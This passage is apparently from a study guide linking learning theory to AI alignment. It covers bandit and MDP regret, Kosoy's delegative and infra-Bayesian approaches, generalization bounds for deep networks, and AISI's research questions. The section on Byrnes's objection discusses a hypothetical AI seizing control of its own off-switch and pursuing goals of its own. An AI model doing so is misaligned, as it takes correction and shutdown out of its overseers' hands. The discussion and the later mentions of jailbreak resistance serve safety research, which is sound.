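Weighted-Majority needs the loss of every expert's advice, including advice the learner did not follow. A bandit learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, so it must sometimes try actions that look inferior in case they are better. Exp3, a standard algorithm, adapts Weighted-Majority to this setting by dividing each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that action, which compensates for the rounds in which that action's loss was not observed. With d actions and T rounds, its regret bound is √(2 d ln(d) T), which is √d times the bound for Weighted-Majority. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is 679 instead of 215. With 10,000 actions,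 the learner has only enough rounds to try each action once, and the bound is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds.

The second convenience is that regret ignores any lasting effects of the learner's choices. Regret in chapter 21 compares the learner with experts on the sequence that actually occurred. If spammers adapt to a filter, a different filter would have received different spam, but the comparison judges both on the same spam. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) represents such effects. The agent is always in some state, such as a robot's position and battery charge, and its action determines both a reward and the probabilities of the next state. Regret now compares the agent's rewards with those that the best *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, would have received in the states it would have reached.

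The usual regret bounds for MDPs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and they grow with the time this takes. Even then, learning can be slow. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes an agent that earns a reward only by typing the right password. A random password of 20 binary digits takes about half a million attempts to guess on average, although the environment is simple to describe and the agent can start again after each failure. Kosoy suggests treating such a password as pure chance rather than something a good learner should discover quickly.

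A *trap* is worse, because the agent can't start again. Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B, and its first choice fixes its reward for ever. In environment 1, A leads to a state with reward 1 in every round, and B to a state with reward 0. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent knows it is in one of the two, but not which. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected regret after T rounds is (1 − p)T in environment 1 and pT in environment 2. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

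There are only two hypotheses here, and a single observation shows which is true, but it comes too late. Randomizing, which defeated Cover's adversary, does not help. An agent that thinks environment 1 is more likely can choose A and do as well as possible by its own beliefs, but it has no guarantee if it is in environment 2.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the two usual ways around the problem. Some researchers assume that the environment has no traps, which amounts to assuming that no mistake is fatal. Others let the agent learn in episodes and start over after each one, which amounts to accepting many fatal mistakes during training. Neither approach is acceptable for a powerful AI system whose worst mistakes would be permanent.

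### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's own answer is to give the agent an advisor. In delegative reinforcement learning, a human and an AI can take the same actions, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the human act. Kosoy assumes that the human never enters a trap and takes an optimal action at least some of the time. The AI takes only actions it is fairly confident the human might take in the same state, and it delegates less as it learns. In the example with actions A and B, the AI would leave the first choice to the human.

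Under these assumptions, she proves a regret bound for a class of finitely many MDPs, each with finitely many states. Others had already studied agents that ask for help, but she knew of no earlier regret bound for that setting. The main weakness is the assumption that the advisor never makes an irreversible mistake, which nobody can promise.

Kosoy proposed a version with weaker assumptions in March 2021, which Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) explains. The human regularly estimates how likely she is to succeed or fail at a task, and by when, if she continues without help. Suppose she correctly puts the chance of disaster in the next hour at no more than 1%. The AI draws five courses of action at random from its model of what she might do, and carries out the one it predicts will leave her most optimistic. If the model is accurate, the chance that any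 of the five is disastrous is at most 5%, by the union bound. The AI takes over only when the expected improvement outweighs this extra risk. The human no longer has to avoid every trap, but she must be able to judge her own chances of failure.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also outlines an approach that starts from a set of actions known to be safe. Trying these may reveal further safe actions, and trying those may reveal more. The approach compares the agent's performance only with policies the agent could discover this way.

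### When no hypothesis is true

The agent's hypothesis class may also not contain the true environment, a problem that delegation does not solve. The book's agnostic guarantees cover this case for prediction, but the theory is much less developed for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

The case is hard to avoid because an agent can only work with hypotheses simple enough to compute with, while the world contains the agent itself and other agents just as complex. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy added that an agent reasoning about improving itself has the same problem, because it cannot have a perfect model of itself.

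*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. In the simplest version of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis contains every distribution with this property, so it leaves the even-numbered bits unconstrained, and they may follow a pattern that no computer could produce.

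The agent acts on such a hypothesis by choosing the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over the set. Suppose it can guess each bit, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or pass and score zero. It guesses 0 for the odd-numbered bits and passes on the even-numbered ones, because no way of guessing those has a positive expected score in the worst case. This guarantees 500 points in 1,000 rounds without any model of the even-numbered bits. An agent with several such hypotheses must also learn which ones hold. The aim is to do about as well in the long run as the worst-case guarantee of any true hypothesis.

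This allows proofs about an environment that the agent cannot fully describe, but the guarantees may be weak. If the even bits are all 1 and no hypothesis in the class captures this, the agent may keep passing and miss another 500 points. Traps also remain a separate problem.

Regret bounds exist for some simple settings. In her master's thesis, Kosoy analysed an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the action. She took the results as further evidence that the approach is viable. The original posts from 2020 are not a good place to start learning the framework, since a note on *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* advises against using them as an introduction and calls their notation obsolete.

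### The case for learning theory, and an objection

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents because she doubts that experiments alone can show how a system will behave at a new scale or in a new domain. A theory would let researchers prove, within a model, that a design is aligned. They would still have to check that the model's assumptions hold in reality, but she prefers this to relying on a chain of informal arguments, any of which may rest on an unstated assumption.

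She starts from learning theory because its regret bounds apply to each environment in a class separately. An agent that is optimal by its own prior beliefs does well on average over many possible worlds, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well in the actual one. A regret bound also limits how long learning takes, which matters if an AI is supposed to learn human values from a realistic amount of evidence.

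Byrnes agrees that such proofs would be valuable but doubts that researchers can get them so indirectly. His example is the worry that an AI might seize control of its own off-switch. As he understands Kosoy's approach, researchers would choose an objective on which seizing the switch scores badly, then prove that the AI scores well. The proof would hardly need to mention off-switches, which Byrnes finds suspiciously easy.

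Kosoy replied with a comparison to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack possible under the model's assumptions, without anyone having to list them. She added that such proofs are not easy and still rest on unproven assumptions.

Byrnes also argues, more specifically, that an AI would have to invent new concepts to predict the consequences of a researcher's ideas better than the researcher can. He thinks this requires it to plan its own thinking, set itself subgoals and learn which lines of thought are useful. Such a system could start pursuing goals of its own, including control of its off-switch, before it had learned to predict well. Nobody could then prove a regret bound for it without first solving the problem the bound was meant to solve.

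Kosoy agreed that an advanced AI would have to learn how to think, and said she was trying to formalize this. In her later work, she calls such systems "metacognitive agents". They can run programs, observe the results, and use what they learn to improve their own reasoning. She denied that her approach overlooks unwanted goals, which in her framework appear as harmful hypotheses in the agent's prior. She also said she was proposing a standard for algorithms to meet, not assuming that they use Bayesian reasoning.

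The comparison with cryptography is a good answer to the suspicion that something must be hidden in an indirect proof, but it does not show that anyone can prove the required bounds for the systems that matter. Kosoy conceded in the same exchange that little could be proved about deep Q-learning, a method that trains neural networks to choose actions, because deep learning was poorly understood.

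## Studying it alone: exercises, weak chapters and deep neural networks

Deep learning is also one of the book's weak points, according to Rafael Harth. His fourteen posts are the fullest account of the book by a reader from the alignment community. In the last post, he called the book the best resource on machine learning he had seen, but weaker than several other textbooks he had tried from MIRI's list. He liked Part I, which he found rigorous and reasonably well explained. He thought Parts II and III had some good chapters and some quite bad ones, including the one on neural networks, as if the authors had run out of inspiration partway through. He admitted to being hard to please, and said that *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a widely admired textbook, had made him angry as soon as he tried to read it.

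Harth covered Part I in three posts. He found Parts II and III easier, but he read only some of chapter 13, on regularization and stability, and left it out. Part IV was too hard for him to cover at one post a week.

The authors suggest two fourteen-week courses for graduate students. The introductory course covers chapters 2 to 4 in the first week, takes chapters 5 and 6 without proofs in the third, and omits chapters 8 and 21. The advanced course spends its first two weeks on chapters 26 and 27 and reaches chapter 21 only in the last week. Neither suits a reader who wants Kosoy's selection (Part I and chapter 21) and needs practice with proofs. Tim van Erven compiled errata for a university course that used the book, and they are worth keeping at hand for anyone working alone.

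### An order of study

The order below draws on both plans. It would fill about six weeks of lectures at the authors' pace, and a reader without a teacher should allow longer. Each step has a test with an answer to check against.

1. Chapters 2 to 4, on finite classes and uniform convergence. Derive both sample-size bounds with the book closed, then apply them to 1,000 rules with ε = δ = 0.05. The answers are 199 examples in the realizable case and 8,478 in the agnostic case. Harth's mix-up of the two formulas is a good reason not to skip this.
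2. Chapters 5 and 6, on no free lunch and VC dimension. Find the VC dimension of the rules that label a point on a line 1 if it lies in either of two intervals. It is 4. Any labelling of four points has at most two separate runs of 1s, but five points labelled 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 need three intervals.
3. Chapter 7, on description length. Work out how many examples reduce the gap in the description-length bound to 0.05 for a 500-bit rule with δ = 0.01. The answer is about 101,060. Then explain why the learner must choose the language first. Otherwise it could give a one-bit name to the rule that memorizes the data.
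4. Chapter 8, on computing time. Rewrite "(a and b) or (c and d)" as a list of conditions that must all hold. The result is "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". Explain why a learner might accept needing more data in exchange for this form.
5. Chapter 21, on online learning. Program Weighted-Majority with 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, and try to invent costs that defeat it. Count the learner's cost in each round as the weighted average of the experts' costs. Its regret can never exceed 67.9, so a higher figure means that the program has a bug.
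6. Chapter 31, on the PAC-Bayes bounds explained below. Derive from its main theorem a bound like the one in chapter 7. The trick is to put all the weight on a single rule after training.

Most of Part II can wait until a reader needs a particular method.

### Exercises and the 2025 course

Harth found the exercises lacking throughout. He thought many were there to save space, either by leaving a lemma's proof to the reader or by squeezing in another topic. He preferred a topology textbook whose first exercises check the definitions and whose later ones give real practice. Chapter 20 supports his criticism, since the proof of its main theorem relies on two inequalities that the reader must prove in exercises 3 and 4. Such problems are good training for research, but a beginner also needs easier ones. The book's website has a solution manual.

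A better source of problems is the online course that Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint ran in March and April 2025. Szucs has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy on the LTA for two years. The course lasted six weeks and took about four hours a week, with one hour of lecture, one of discussion and two of problems. The organizers wanted people with the mathematical skill of a university mathematics major but did not require any particular background knowledge. Their announcement mentioned PAC learning, VC dimension, sample complexity, bandits and Markov decision processes, including those in which the agent cannot observe the state directly.

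Applicants had to attempt two entry questions, one meant to be fairly straightforward and one challenging, and could submit partial solutions. As an incentive to finish, participants got their $200 fee back in parts, $25 for each week they attended and the last $50 on completing the course.

The organizers have no plans for another round, but the lectures, notes, homework and recordings of the homework discussions have been online since October 2025. Someone studying alone can attempt a problem set and then watch others discuss it, which is the closest substitute for a teacher that this material has.

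### What chapter 20 proves about neural networks

None of this fills the book's largest gap, its account of neural networks. In chapter 20, the designer fixes a graph of neurons and connections, and the hypothesis class contains one rule for every choice of weights on the connections. If each neuron outputs only the sign of its weighted input, the VC dimension of this class is at most on the order of E log E, where E is the number of connections.

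The proof works by counting the ways a network can label m points. By Sauer's lemma, a neuron with k incoming connections can label them in at most (em)^k ways, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying these bounds over all neurons gives at most (em)^E labellings for the whole network. To shatter the m points, the network must be able to produce all 2^m labellings, so 2^m ≤ (em)^E, and m cannot be much larger than E log E.

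With smooth sigmoid neurons, the VC dimension can reach the order of E². If a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, the VC dimension is again of order E.

A network with size on the order of T² can express any function that a computer can calculate in T steps. But finding the weights with the lowest empirical error is NP-hard, even for a network with a single hidden layer of four neurons. The book presents stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch, as a heuristic that one can only hope will work.

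Deep learning has worked far better than these theorems would lead a reader to expect. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with success on real data. The results on sample size are more puzzling.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the puzzle famous in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A network with 1,649,402 parameters fitted the training set perfectly both times. It classified 85.75% of new pictures correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels with no retuning of the training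 procedure.

The bounds in Part I are too large to be useful here. If each of the network's 1,649,402 parameters is stored in 32 bits, the finite-class bound for the agnostic case, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, is about 7.3 billion training pictures, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

A sharper estimate of VC dimension would not help, because both experiments used the same network and training method. Any measure that ignores the labels gives the same value for the network that learned as for the one that memorized. The usual safeguards against overfitting did not explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues had turned them off in the two CIFAR-10 runs above, and turning them on raised the accuracy on true labels only to about 89%.

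*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why training can't be limited to a small, simple part of the class that is the same for all data. If it were, the gap between empirical and true error would be small. Random labels force a high true error, so the empirical error would also have been high, but it was almost zero.

Researchers then tried bounds that depend on the trained weights, for instance on how far training had moved them. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter tested several of these bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits. With ten times as much training data, the error on new digits fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds grew by a factor of about 4.8. This problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

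Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a more general result. In some artificial settings, gradient descent finds rules that are almost always right on fresh data but make mistakes in tiny regions whose location depends on the training set. A uniform convergence bound must cover every likely dataset, including one that falls entirely within the regions where one of these rules fails. The bound is therefore nearly worthless, even when the class contains only the good rules that training produces. They noted that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

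### Bounds that depend on the rule learned

A more successful approach goes back to chapter 7 of the book, where the error bound for a rule depends on the length of that rule's description. Chapter 31 generalizes it. Before seeing the data, the learner chooses a probability distribution P over the rules, called the prior. After training it has another distribution, Q, and makes each prediction with a rule drawn at random from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies the *PAC-Bayes* bound

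L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √((D(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))).

Here L_D(Q) and L_S(Q) are the average true and empirical errors of rules drawn from Q, and m is the number of training examples. D(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. The size of the class does not appear in the bound. If Q puts all its weight on one rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is small if h had a high prior weight.

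A bound of this kind can distinguish learning from memorizing. Random labels cannot be compressed, so a rule that reproduces 50,000 of them in ten categories takes at least 166,000 bits to describe, on average. The error bound is then greater than 1 and gives no guarantee, which is correct for a rule that has only memorized. A network that has learned from true labels may have a much shorter description.

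In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues on these grounds that deep learning never required a new theory of generalization. To get a bound, one trains a network, measures its training error, compresses the network, and puts the compressed file size into the formula. For a network with millions of parameters, this gave an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error, with at least 95% confidence.

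Wilson also reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour with much simpler models. One is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise perfectly. He concludes that a learner does not need a small class if it prefers simple rules within a large one. He cites section 7.3 of the book for the basic idea. The book was in print two years before Zhang and colleagues posed the problem, but its chapter 20 does not use the idea.

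Nagarajan and Kolter had shown that PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in their artificial settings, but such bounds can still be informative for particular networks trained on real data. A more serious limitation is that the bound applies after training. It can certify that a compressible network generalizes, but it doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks. Wilson considers it an open question why this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

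The same approach now works for language models, for which Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds in 2024 by drastically compressing the models. Marc Finzi and colleagues, including Kolter, then showed in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that the bounds can improve as models grow, if the training data grows in proportion.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest bounds so far, using a way to describe a model without listing its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, and a "teacher" trained on real text selects which ones the student learns from. Anyone who knows the student's starting point can rebuild the trained student from these selections, so they are enough to describe it. The selections take few bits to record when student and teacher already agree. For models with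 a billion parameters, the resulting bounds are tighter than those from storing each parameter in 4 bits, even if we generously assume that such rounding loses no accuracy. The number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew. If that trend continues, the guaranteed maximum gap between training and test performance will shrink towards zero.

These guarantees are limited in scope. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for bounds that leave the trained model unchanged, because a bound for a compressed model need not hold for the original. Likewise, Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student but not the teacher. All of these bounds concern average performance on data like the training data, so a language model could have a tight bound and still behave badly on a rare kind of prompt or on one written by an attacker.

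Francis Bach's *Learning Theory from First Principles* (2024) is the best textbook complement on large networks. It has a chapter on models with more parameters than examples, including "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Another chapter continues from online learning to bandits, a topic *Understanding Machine Learning* leaves out. Bach gives much less space to VC dimension and does not develop the Littlestone dimension, so his book does not replace Part I and chapter 21 of *Understanding Machine Learning*.

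### Singular learning theory

Some alignment researchers prefer instead to use *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Two models can perform equally well in training but behave differently once their inputs change, so these researchers hope to use the theory to find out which algorithm a network has learned and how the training data led to it.

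The theory studies the shape of the loss around a good solution. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². The weights whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If the excess is w⁴ instead, they lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the first range shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2) and the second in proportion to ε^(1/4). The exponent is the *learning coefficient*, and a low value means many settings of the weights have nearly the minimum loss.

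With n examples, a Bayesian learner in effect favours the solution with the lowest value of n times its average training loss plus its learning coefficient times ln(n). With little data, it may favour a simple solution that fits slightly worse. As n grows, the loss term dominates, and the learner can switch abruptly to a more complex solution that fits better. Supporters of the theory hope to detect similar changes while a network trains, and eventually to choose training data that leads to the algorithms they want.

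This theory overlaps with the compression approach, since Wilson also links flat regions of the loss to simple solutions. He warns that the usual measure of flatness changes when the same model is rewritten with different parameters. The learning coefficient does not have this defect. But the theory describes Bayesian learners, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. The link from the shape of the loss to the learned algorithm is also still partly a hypothesis. The theory's supporters call it one of the best bets for a unified theory of deep learning, but accept that its success would not be enough to guarantee safety.

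### What the Alignment Project asks of learning theory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants work on both approaches, and on Kosoy's, through its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. *Learning Theory*, part of the project's research agenda, starts from the problem that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. Several of its open questions build directly on chapters of the book.

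Kosoy's "ambiguous online learning" builds on chapter 21. A learner may give several possible labels instead of one, and the setting has its own version of the Littlestone dimension. AISI asks whether researchers can extend this dimension to deep networks, and whether it would then predict resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Another is to find an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero even if the environment contains traps and may lie outside the hypothesis class. AISI suggests password-guessing games as a test and knows of no earlier work on this. The earlier example of actions A and B shows that no algorithm can guarantee this in general, so any solution will need an extra assumption, such as access to a trustworthy advisor.

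In a third question, AISI asks for a PAC-Bayes or compression bound on the probability that a jailbreak still succeeds when a model checks its own output. The PAC-Bayes theorem in chapter 31 assumes i.i.d. examples, but attackers do not draw their prompts from a fixed distribution, so a useful answer would need more than this theorem.

AISI also wants a language for hypotheses that favours short descriptions but still lets an agent plan in a reasonable amount of computing time. Chapter 7 covers the preference for short descriptions, and chapter 8 covers computing time. AISI also wants to know whether the learning coefficients from singular learning theory, measured during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty.
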